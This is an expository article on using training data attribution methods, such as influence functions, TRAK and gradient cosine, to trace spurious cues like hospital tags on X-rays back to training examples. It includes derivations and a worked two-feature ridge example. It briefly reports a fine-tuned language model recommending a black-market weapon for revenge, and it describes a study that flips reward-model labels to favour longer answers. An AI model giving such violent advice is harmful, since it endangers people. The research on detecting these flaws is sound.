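# Using data attribution to find spurious cues in training sets, and how accurately it locates them

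## Spurious cues and the two ways of tracing them

A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task the model's builders want it to learn. A classifier can learn such a cue and still look accurate. Researchers use training data attribution to look for these cues. Its methods score each training example by its effect on something the trained model does, usually its loss (its measure of error) on chosen held-out examples. The scores may identify the examples from which the model learned the cue. Feature attribution methods, which are better known, score the pixels or words within a single input. Researchers have used the two kinds of methods separately and together.

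*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a trained neural network for detecting knee arthritis in radiographs, which a hospital is due to use. Without the engineer's knowledge, the network actually detects a hospital tag in the image. A network can learn to do this if the tag appears mostly on images of arthritic knees in the training set, because the tag then usually predicts the right answer and is easier to detect than arthritis in the joint.

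The engineer is invented, but real hospitals do leave such marks. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of new radiographs from these two sites. Heatmaps showed that it had picked up on, among other things, a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. Knowing the hospital also helps predict the diagnosis. Ranking the radiographs by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a ranking puts a random sick patient above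 a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. However, the heatmaps came from the network trained to identify the hospital, and Zech and colleagues did not show that their pneumonia network used the token.

### What makes a cue spurious

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal definition of a spurious cue, which it calls an artifact. Let f(x) be 1 if the input x has a certain feature and 0 otherwise. Let D be the distribution that the training examples come from, and D* the ideal distribution, which represents the task we want the model to learn. The feature is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the label y in D but not in D*. Nobody can sample from D* directly, so the paper suggests imagining, as a stand-in, well-trained experts who carefully label inputs drawn from the cases the model will meet in practice.

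The definition is easy to apply to a photographer's signature that happens to appear on every picture of a waterbird and on no picture of a landbird, but harder to apply to the water behind the bird, because waterbirds really do spend their time on water. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls the first kind of correlation sampling-induced and the second world-induced. If D* were simply the world as it is, the water would count as a legitimate feature. The survey instead defines relevance by the task, so if the goal is to classify birds by their bodies, the background is irrelevant however often it predicts the right answer.

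The same problem is more serious in medicine. Chest tubes treat collapsed lungs, so they appear on many X-rays of the condition. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that detects the tube could miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department, where patients do not have a tube yet. They add that a model that exploits common medical practice may generalize well to other hospitals and still have little clinical use. Since no score computed from the training data can settle whether a cue is spurious, someone who knows the field has to decide, as Adebayo and colleagues also insist.

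A cue often comes from a confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the label. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) gives the example of two sites that supply lung scans. One uses only Siemens scanners and the other only Philips, and smoking is more common near the first, so certain nodules are too. The site is the confounder, and the look of a Siemens scan is the cue. In the pneumonia data, the hospital is the confounder and the metal token is one of its cues. The hospital was linked to the label, probably for two reasons. Most of the Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that turned Mount Sinai's written reports into labels also recorded positives more readily. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that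 many papers use "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "Clever Hans behavior" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic) and "confounder" interchangeably. It helps to distinguish the confounder from the cue, because erasing the token from a film leaves every other trace of the hospital in place.

An aligned training example fits the correlation between the cue and the label, like an arthritic knee with the tag or a healthy knee without it. A counterexample goes against the correlation, like a healthy knee with the tag. Some papers, including *Learning from Failure* (2020), call counterexamples bias-conflicting samples. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a set of cat photographs in which most of the cats are dark, so the light-furred cats are the bias-conflicting samples.

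### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

When a cue correlates with a label in the training data, a model may or may not come to rely on it, meaning use it to predict the label. Models often do because the label doesn't specify which features to use. The label "waterbird", for example, doesn't specify feathers or feet. *Navigating Shortcuts* lists two further reasons: the cue may be simpler to learn than the real feature, and it may be less noisy.

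Still, a model may not use a strong correlation in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for cues in MultiNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one pattern, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no". This pattern is strongly associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 10.01), but neither of the two language models they examined, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on it. Of ten patterns that passed their statistical filter, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data, so correlations in a dataset aren't enough to show which cues a model uses.

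To test whether a model relies on a cue, one can change the cue and see whether the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues take inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it, add the cue, and measure the fraction of predictions that switch to that class. They treat the model as relying on the cue if the fraction is above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the fraction is below 0.1. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar test with laterality markers, the marks on a film that indicate left or right. Swapping the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film moved the predicted odds in the direction of the marker, and moved them more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The comparison with random patches is needed because almost any edit affects a network a little. A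 cruder test is to remove the suspected cue. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a network that had learned to recognize frontal views from films with text on them lost accuracy when the text was removed. In language data, it is harder to change a cue without changing anything else. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model rewrite the sentences and another check that the meaning was preserved, and they acknowledge that such an edit cannot hold everything else fixed.

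Ordinary validation does not catch a model's reliance on a spurious cue, because the training and validation sets usually come from the same collection and carry the same correlation. A model that uses the cue therefore scores well, often better than one that does not. Zech and colleagues showed this by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network reached an AUC of 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from a third hospital system in Indiana. When almost all the pneumonia came from one of the two hospitals, Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new films from the same two hospitals but was only 0.641 in Indiana. Validation on the hospitals' own films would thus have favored the network that did worse elsewhere. Indiana supplied only 39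 films with pneumonia, so the AUC there is imprecise, but the gap is much too wide to be due to chance.

Testing at an outside hospital is the obvious remedy, but it is still uncommon. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%).

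### Groups and worst-group accuracy

If the cue is known, accuracy on the group where the model does worst is a better measure than average accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use this measure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, with one group for each combination of label and cue. Their Waterbirds dataset, now a standard test, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The table shows their results for ordinarily trained models and a more recent result from Ravuru and Srivastava for BERT on a collection of online comments.

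| Dataset | Label | Cue | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 92.6% | 59.0% | Ravuru and Srivastava |

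The difficulty of the worst group explains little of the accuracy gap on Waterbirds. A training method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimizes the loss on the worst group gets 91.4% accuracy on that group and 93.5% on average, according to the comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025). The gap also doesn't show up in training, where the ordinary models in the first three rows classified at least 99.9% of examples correctly even in the worst group. This suggests that they had memorized the counterexamples instead of learning from them.

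Worst-group accuracy can be measured only after someone has named the cue and marked which examples have it. The engineer with the knee network can do neither. She needs a method that uses the model's behavior to find the cue, and data attribution is a candidate.

### Granular and abstract cues

How easy a cue is to find depends on its form. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call a cue granular if it is a discrete unit of the input, such as one word. For example, film reviews on IMDB sometimes include the reviewer's own rating, and a sentiment classifier can use "8/10" instead of the rest of the text. The equivalent in an image is a hospital tag, which occupies a single patch.

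An abstract cue is a pattern that no single unit contains. The best-known example in text is word overlap. In natural language inference data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first tends to follow from it, so a model may learn to count shared words. Such a model will accept that "the banker is tall" follows from a sentence about a banker in a tall building. Background blur, one of the cues that Adebayo and colleagues planted in their images, is similar in that it covers a large area and a person may not notice it.

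A single confounder, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken, can leave both a local cue and cues spread across the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect this is because hospitals take, process and compress their images differently. Highlighting only the metal token would be correct but would miss most of the regions that identify the hospital.

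### What each kind of attribution leaves out

Feature attribution, often called saliency, splits one prediction into contributions from the parts of the input. For an image, a simple method is to cover one patch at a time with gray and record how far the output falls. Computing the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes, takes less computation. Both methods produce a map of the input with the important parts highlighted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that most of these methods measure association relative to some reference, not the effect of intervening on a feature, so the map alone does not establish that the model relies on the highlighted parts.

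Training data attribution traces a model's predictions to its training examples. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the techniques are much the same as those for tracing predictions to pixels. The direct method is to leave one example out, retrain, and see what changes. Doing that for every example takes too much computation to be practical even for small models, according to *Concept Influence* (2026), so most practical methods estimate the effect of retraining. Influence functions, for instance, do this using the model's gradients and curvature. The output is a ranking of the training examples by their influence on a given prediction or set of predictions.

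*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes both gaps. A saliency map may highlight a zebra's stripes, but it does not show whether the network learned stripes from zebras or from something unrelated in the training set. A ranking of training images may put one image at the top without showing which region of it mattered.

Saliency also can only highlight what is in the input being examined. If the engineer examines knee images without a tag, no saliency map will show the tag as a cue. Word overlap is hard to detect for a different reason. In the test sentence pairs that researchers use to expose this cue, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, so the overlap does not stand out whichever words the method highlights.

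The ranking doesn't show which feature made an example influential, so a person has to guess. An X-ray of a tagged, arthritic knee at the top of the list could be there because of the tag, the exposure, the angle of the leg or the arthritis. To test how well people can identify such cues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted some in movie reviews, such as particular adjectives or first names, and asked nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing to find them. Students who saw only the influential training reviews identified 3.7% of the cues, and most gave up early. With saliency on the misclassified reviews, they identified 31.6%. The sample was small, and the planted cues were single words, which suits saliency.

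Three questions about a method need separate answers, so that it isn't credited with more than it has done. The first is whether it shows that something is wrong. For the knee network, that means an engineer who has never heard of the tag would look at the output and refuse to deploy the network. The second is whether it finds the responsible examples, which are the films that taught the network to use the tag. A film can carry the tag without having contributed much. Adebayo and colleagues found that success at this second task need not help the engineer. Influence rankings did bring up more training images with the cue when a model relied on it, but only someone who already knew the cue could choose the right input to start from, and users who did not know it failed to reject the bad models. The third is whether the method finds the responsible part of those examples, which for the knee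 films means highlighting the tag and not the joint.

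## Scoring every training example against a validation loss

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how a validation loss would change if one training example had been left out. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) extended them to neural networks.

The validation target is the loss used to score the training examples. For the knee network, it could be the loss on an image of a healthy knee that carries the hospital tag.

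### From one example's weight to the validation loss

Suppose training finds the parameters that minimize the total loss over the training set, including any penalty on large parameter values. If one training example, z, is given a small extra weight ε, training minimizes the total loss plus ε times the loss on z, and the best parameters move slightly. Setting ε to −1 would cancel the loss on z, which is equivalent to removing z from the training set.

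How far do the parameters move? The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so at the old parameters the total loss contributes nothing to the gradient. Only ε g_z remains, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. If the parameters shift by a small amount Δ, the gradient of the total loss changes by HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. At the new minimum the two terms cancel, so HΔ + ε g_z = 0 and

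Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g_z.

It remains to carry this shift over to the validation loss. If g_val is the gradient of the validation loss, a small shift Δ changes that loss by g_valᵀ Δ, or −ε g_valᵀ H⁻¹ g_z. Setting ε to −1 gives the score:

s(z) = g_valᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

Removing z therefore changes the validation loss by about s(z). A positive score means the loss would rise without z, so z is helpful, and a negative score means z is harmful. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign because they measure the effect of adding weight to z. They also average the training loss instead of summing it, so they divide by the number of training examples to get the effect of removing one.

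Besides similarity, the score depends on the model's error on the training example and on the rest of the training set. Koh and Liang point out that in logistic regression, g_z grows with the model's error on z, so an example that the model already fits well has little influence, however closely it resembles the validation example. The H⁻¹ factor accounts for the other training examples by giving more influence to an example that pushes the parameters in a direction that barely raises the others' loss. To show that this factor matters, Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images against one test image of a 7. Without H⁻¹, every 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, but when they included it, many of the harmful images were 7s that the model treated as very different from the test image.

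### A case small enough to check by hand

A model with two weights can show how the scores treat a spurious cue. Each training example has a core feature and a cue, and every label is 1. Nine aligned examples have the features (1, 2), and one counterexample has (1, −2). The core feature alone predicts the label perfectly, but the cue is larger in magnitude and has the same sign as the label in nine of the ten examples. The model is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. It minimizes half the sum of the squared errors plus half the squared length of the weight vector.

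For this model, H is the sum of xxᵀ over the ten examples, plus the identity matrix, which comes from the penalty:

H = [11, 16; 16, 41], with determinant 195.

The weights are H⁻¹(10, 16) = (154/195, 16/195), or about (0.790, 0.082), so the model relies mostly on the core feature and somewhat on the cue. It predicts 0.954 for an aligned example but only 0.626 for the counterexample.

Take as the validation example another counterexample, (1, −2) with label 1. The error on it is 0.626 − 1 = −0.374, and the loss is half the square of that, 0.0701. The gradient of a squared loss is the error times the features, so g_val = (−0.374, 0.749). Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives (−0.1401, 0.0730). This vector depends only on the validation example, and its dot product with each training gradient gives the scores:

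- For an aligned example, the error is −0.046 and the gradient is (−0.0462, −0.0923). The score is 0.0065 − 0.0067, or about −0.00027.
- For the counterexample, the gradient is the same as g_val. The score is 0.0525 + 0.0546, or about +0.107.

The signs are correct, since the counterexample helps and the aligned examples harm. But the counterexample's score is about 400 times larger in magnitude than an aligned example's. One reason is that the model fits the aligned examples well, so their gradients are small. The other is that the two parts of each aligned example's score nearly cancel. The core feature contributes +0.0065, because what the model learns from it also holds for the validation example, and the cue contributes −0.0067. Bacha and George split up the predictions of a two-feature ridge model in the same way, to show that a score for a whole example can be broken down by feature.

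Sorting these ten examples by the size of their scores would put the counterexample far ahead, and the nine that taught the model to use the cue would look almost irrelevant. The counterexample is the only one that trains the model not to use the cue.

### Versions for large networks

For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, too many to invert it directly. Koh and Liang instead follow the order of the ridge calculation and compute H⁻¹g_val first, using an iterative method that only needs products of H with a vector. Each product takes about as much compute as a gradient. Each training example then requires only one gradient and one dot product. However, the first step often takes thousands of iterations, according to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

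A network's Hessian may also have no usable inverse. Large networks have many equally good sets of parameters, so the loss is flat in some directions. Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum, at a point where some of the curvature can be negative. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, replacing H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹. Grosse and colleagues also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and keeps only the loss's curvature with respect to those outputs, which is never negative.

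According to Grosse and colleagues, the score with these repairs estimates how the parameters would respond to extra weight on z if both the parameters and the network's outputs had to stay close to their current values. It no longer estimates the result of retraining from scratch.

Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, explain damping as a way to account for the limited length of training. In directions where the loss curves sharply, the parameters have had time to settle, and the undamped formula is about right. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the parameters have moved, so the undamped formula gives much too large a response. A damping constant of 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of steps roughly corrects for this.

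One training run also can't establish what the model would have been without an example, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that influence functions describe how the distribution of possible models shifts when an example is missing. They prove that the effect of an example's weight, tracked step by step through a long enough training run, converges to the influence formula, apart from a component in the flat directions. The proof needs conditions on the learning rate and the loss surface, but not a single minimum. A score for an individual network is therefore best read as describing what this training set tends to produce.

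The **gradient dot product**, the simplest version, drops H and scores each example by g_valᵀ g_z. Bacha and George derive it from a single training step, where the dot product determines whether a small update that lowers the loss on z lowers or raises the validation loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which compares three current methods on language models, describes the dot product as needing by far the least compute, since it requires no pass over the training data to estimate the curvature. Its drawback, shown by the experiment with 1s and 7s, is that it ignores how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters.

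K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates H in a form that is easy to invert. It relies on the gradient for a layer's weights being the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. K-FAC treats the layers as independent of each other, which splits H into one block per layer. Within a layer, it treats the inputs and the output gradients as statistically independent, so each block factors into two small matrices, and inverting these inverts the block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries and each factor has about a million.

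EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) relaxes the second assumption. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one from the data. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence in language models of up to 52 billion parameters, though only for the multilayer perceptron layers. The correction requires an extra pass over the data, which may not be worthwhile. Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically on a small set of queries, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, and used plain K-FAC for their main results.

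**TRAK.** Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, take a different route and turn the network into a logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good formula for leaving one example out. They proceed in five steps:

1. Approximate the network as linear around its trained parameters, with the log-odds of the correct label as its output. This makes it a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of that output.
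2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix. This shortens it from one entry per parameter to a few thousand entries or fewer, while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients.
3. Apply a simplified form of the leave-one-out formula. If φ is the shortened gradient of the validation example, φ_i that of training example i, Φ the matrix of all the training gradients and p_i the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example i, the score is φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_i(1 − p_i).
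4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average.
5. Shrink every score toward zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

Since TRAK scores the log-odds of the correct answer instead of the loss, a positive score still means the example helps. ΦᵀΦ replaces H and is small enough to invert exactly.

The projection in step 2 can lose information. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that too few dimensions can shrink the scores of influential examples until they are hard to tell from those of unrelated ones. Averaging in step 4 improves the scores by reducing the noise from random training. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) measures the improvement by the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs after retraining on random subsets. For a small network that classifies handwritten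 digits, the correlation rose from 0.122 with one trained model to 0.275 with five. Averaging over 25 passes through a single trained model, with random units switched off and a new projection each time, took less compute and gave a correlation of 0.316.

Steps 4 and 5 matter particularly for spurious cues. In step 4, Park and colleagues train on random subsets, partly to deal with duplicated examples and redundant features. A common cue is a redundant feature because many examples teach it. Step 5 can hide such a cue because it assumes that each prediction depends on only a few training examples. Thresholding would erase a signal like nine aligned examples with scores of −0.00027. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of TRAK without the thresholding step to find the examples behind a model's failures on minority groups.

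### Why outliers come out on top

Plain influence functions often return the same few odd examples for very different validation examples. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, by taking the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The resulting 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different images. On average, the network gave these images a probability of 0.511 for their correct label. Many such examples are mislabeled or unusual.

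This happens because a high-loss training example has a large gradient g_z. Giving it more weight moves the parameters a long way, which changes the loss on almost any validation example. Its score is high because of this general effect, not because it is closely related to the particular validation example.

Barshan and colleagues therefore ask which training example would most affect the validation loss if reweighting it could move the parameters by only a fixed distance. To find it, they divide each example's score by the length of the parameter shift, ‖H⁻¹g_z‖, and call the result θ-relative influence. A second version, ℓ-relative influence, limits the change in the model's losses instead and divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself, √(g_zᵀH⁻¹g_z). In both versions, the score depends only on the direction of the parameter shift, not its size. With relative influence,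 the lists for the same 10,000 test images contained about 26,430 different training images, to which the network gave an average probability of 0.928.

Gradient cosine does the same for the dot product by dividing it by the lengths of both gradients. Bacha and George chose it for their work on images, partly because it takes little compute and partly because it had done best in an earlier comparison at selecting training examples that make sense to people.

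The table applies these formulas to the ridge example. The last column shows how many times larger the counterexample's score is.

| Score | Formula | Aligned example | Counterexample | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | g_valᵀ H⁻¹ g_z | −0.00027 | 0.107 | 403 |
| ℓ-relative influence | influence ÷ √(g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_z) | −0.018 | 0.327 | 19 |
| Gradient dot product | g_valᵀ g_z | −0.052 | 0.701 | 14 |
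| θ-relative influence | influence ÷ ‖H⁻¹ g_z‖ | −0.104 | 0.678 | 6.5 |
| Gradient cosine | dot product ÷ (‖g_val‖ ‖g_z‖) | −0.6 | 1 | 1.7 |

Gradient cosine clearly identifies the aligned examples as harmful. The counterexample gets the maximum score of 1 because it is identical to the validation example. However, a normalized score no longer estimates the change in the validation loss. An aligned example's cosine of −0.6 means that it pushes the model in the wrong direction, but removing it lowers the loss by only 0.0003.

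Normalizing can also push odd examples to the top of the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length, so a single word counts for more in a very short text. When they looked for the sentences behind facts that a model had learned from Wikipedia, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name and a date.

Whether to normalize depends on what the engineer is looking for. Barshan and colleagues acknowledge that high-loss examples may be just what someone debugging a model wants. If a model relies on a cue, examples that contradict the cue tend to have a high loss, so a plain influence ranking may reveal the cue through them. But mislabeled examples also have a high loss, and the ranking alone does not separate the two. An engineer who wants the examples the model learned the cue from has to look among those it fits well, and normalizing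 makes these easier to see.

### Removing examples together

A negligible score for each aligned example does not mean that the aligned examples are negligible as a group. The influence of a group is the sum of its members' scores, because the derivation treats the effect of reweighting as linear. The ridge model is small enough to retrain and compare:

| Aligned examples removed | Fall in validation loss, from the scores | Actual fall | New weights (core, cue) | Prediction for an aligned input |
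|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | (0.790, 0.082) | 0.954 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | (0.787, 0.080) | 0.948 |
| 8 | 0.0021 | 0.0145 | (0.667, 0) | 0.667 |
| 9 | 0.0024 | 0.0562 | (0.167, −0.333) | −0.5 |

The estimate is good for removing one example, but it is too small by a factor of about 7 for removing eight and by a factor of more than 20 for removing all nine. This is because the aligned examples are redundant. When one is removed, the other eight still teach the model the same thing, so little changes. Each score measures only this small change, not the larger effect of removing an example once the others have also been removed.

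*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula that makes this exact for identical copies of one example and a squared loss. The actual change in a prediction is the estimated change divided by 1 − kh, where k is the number of copies removed and h = xᵀH⁻¹x is the share of the curvature in the example's direction that one copy supplies. For an aligned example, h is 21/195, or about 0.108, so removing one copy multiplies the estimated change by 1.12, removing eight multiplies it by 7.2, and removing nine by 32.5. The nine scores give an estimated rise of 0.0064 in the prediction for the validation example. Multiplying this by 32.5 gives 0.208, which matches the actual rise from 0.626 to 0.833 to within rounding.

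A single example can cause the same problem if no other training example resembles it. The counterexample's score predicts that removing it would raise the validation loss by 0.107, but the actual rise is 1.19, eleven times as much. Without the counterexample, the core feature and the cue always occur together, and the model puts twice as much weight on the cue as on the core feature.

Koh and colleagues tested the estimates on real data by training logistic regression models on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Most groups were made of similar examples, such as those with similar features or gradients, because the effects of removing such groups should be the hardest to estimate. The absolute errors were often large, and the estimates were usually too small. But the estimates still ranked the groups well,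 with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between estimated and actual effects. For groups whose removal lowered the test loss, the estimates were not generally too small. Removing the aligned examples in the ridge model also lowers the test loss, but there the estimates are too small.

So the summed scores of a suspected group, such as all the films with a hospital tag, may still show whether that group matters more than others, even if they understate by how much. This is only an empirical pattern, and Koh and colleagues constructed artificial cases in which the ranking fails or the estimate even has the wrong sign. They also left open whether their findings apply to neural networks. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term for interactions within a group and shows that it brings the estimates closer to the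 actual effects in linear models.

When a spurious cue is common, responsibility for it is divided among many training examples. If thousands of training images carry the tag, each may score close to zero, and the top-ranked images may include none that did much to make the model rely on it. Grosse and colleagues found a similar spread in language models. A few training sequences had much more influence than the rest, but they did not account for most of the total influence on a typical response. It therefore makes more sense to look for what many low-scoring examples have in common than to study the top few one by one.

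The ridge model also shows the risk of using only a counterexample as the validation target. Removing eight aligned examples balances the training set, and the model then gives the cue zero weight, as an engineer would want. But removing a ninth lowers the validation loss much further, from 0.056 to 0.014, because the model learns the cue in reverse, with a weight of −1/3. On aligned inputs, this model predicts −0.5 where the right answer is 1, and the loss rises from 0.001 to 1.125. The engineer could not have foreseen this from the scores, which rate every aligned example as harmful, including the ninth, which kept the cue from reversing. Jain and colleagues similarly note that, when a target is weighted by group, putting all the weight on the worst group is a poor choice if the model does badly on more than one.

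## Choosing the validation target

The influence formula works for any validation target that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, not just a loss. If q is the gradient of the target, the score of a training example z is s(z) = qᵀH⁻¹g_z, which estimates how much the target would rise after retraining without z. Only q depends on the target, so the choice of q determines what the scores measure.

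Accuracy itself can't be the target. As Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, point out, a small change in the parameters either leaves accuracy exactly as it was or makes it jump, so it has no usable gradient. Researchers have used these smooth targets instead:

| Target | q | What the engineer needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on one error | ∇ℓ(z_val) | One misclassified example and its correct label |
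| Average loss on a challenge set | average of ∇ℓ over the set | Examples that break the suspected correlation |
| Contrast | ∇ℓ(correct output) − ∇ℓ(wrong output) | A wrong output and a minimally corrected version |
| Concept direction | ∇(v · a(x)) | A direction v in the model's activations a(x) that stands for the concept |

### The loss on one error

If the target is the loss on one image of a healthy knee that the network misclassifies as arthritic, the training examples with the most negative scores are those that pushed the network toward the mistake. This target requires less prior knowledge than any other in the table. But a training image can get a large score because it resembles the misclassified image in ways unrelated to the tag.

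In text, influential training examples often resemble the test example in wording. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked at errors on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that the most influential training questions tended to have the same structure as the test question. For a test question about whether veterinary science is the same as veterinary medicine, the most influential training question was about whether one basil was the same as another.

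Such a match may be incidental, or the model may rely on the wording. To check, Pezeshkpour and colleagues rephrased the test questions. Changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?" reverses the correct answer, but only 23% of the model's predictions changed. The model apparently did not follow the meaning of these questions, so the surface match was a useful lead here.

*Concept Influence* describes a less useful target. A fine-tuned language model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. With this answer as the target, influence functions pointed mainly to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, which related to the answer's incidental details instead of its violence.

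### A set built to break the correlation

Averaging over many errors reduces this problem. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients, so a training example's score against a set of errors is the mean of its scores against the individual errors. Averaging tends to cancel the quirks of each error and preserve what they share. For the knee network, a suitable set would contain healthy knees with the tag and arthritic knees without it.

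An ordinary validation set will not do, because it has the same correlation as the training set. The ridge model from the previous section, with its nine aligned training examples and one counterexample, shows what goes wrong:

| Validation examples | Score of each aligned training example | Score of the training counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| One counterexample | −0.00027 | +0.107 |
| One aligned example | +0.00023 | −0.00027 |
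| Nine aligned, one counterexample | +0.00018 | +0.010 |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.00002 | +0.053 |

With an aligned validation example, the attribution scores have the opposite signs from those the engineer needs. The counterexample looks harmful, although deleting it would make the model rely on the cue much more. If the validation set has the same nine-to-one mix as the training set, all ten training examples look helpful, so the scores don't reveal the cue.

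This happens in larger models too. Training ends roughly where the gradients of the training examples cancel, apart from any penalty on large weights. The gradients of held-out examples with the same mix therefore also nearly cancel, and the small remainder comes from the penalty and overfitting, not from the cue.

In the ridge model, a balanced validation set gives scores with the right signs, although the aligned examples' scores are tiny. A set of only counterexamples gives larger scores but also favors a model that has learned the cue in reverse. Engineers can also weight the groups unequally, and some methods infer the groups without labels.

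Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, measured how much the choice of validation set matters. They studied a reward model, a network that learns to score a chatbot's answers from pairs in which a person has marked the better answer. In a training set of 15,000 pairs, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer answer, then used influence scores to look for the flipped pairs.

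The scores separated flipped from unflipped pairs with an AUC of 0.800 when the better answer in every validation pair was the shorter one. When the better answer was always the longer one, the AUC fell to 0.202, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the scores mostly ranked the pairs in the wrong order. Combining the two validation sets worked, but less well than using the short-answer set alone. About 50 validation pairs gave most of the benefit.

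The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Among the 100 most harmful pairs in the original data, annotators judged 47 to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. However, a flipped label is easier to find than a spurious cue because the label itself is wrong. An X-ray of an arthritic knee with a hospital tag is correctly labeled but still trains the network to use the tag.

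Min and colleagues also knew which bias they were looking for when they built their validation set. So did Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who call building a useful one the biggest challenge for attribution-based methods. To test whether their methods could find ratings in film reviews, they used only test reviews that contained a rating. For word overlap, they used sentence pairs from HANS, a dataset designed to expose that cue. These tests show that attribution can trace a known cue back to the training data, but not that it can discover an unknown one.

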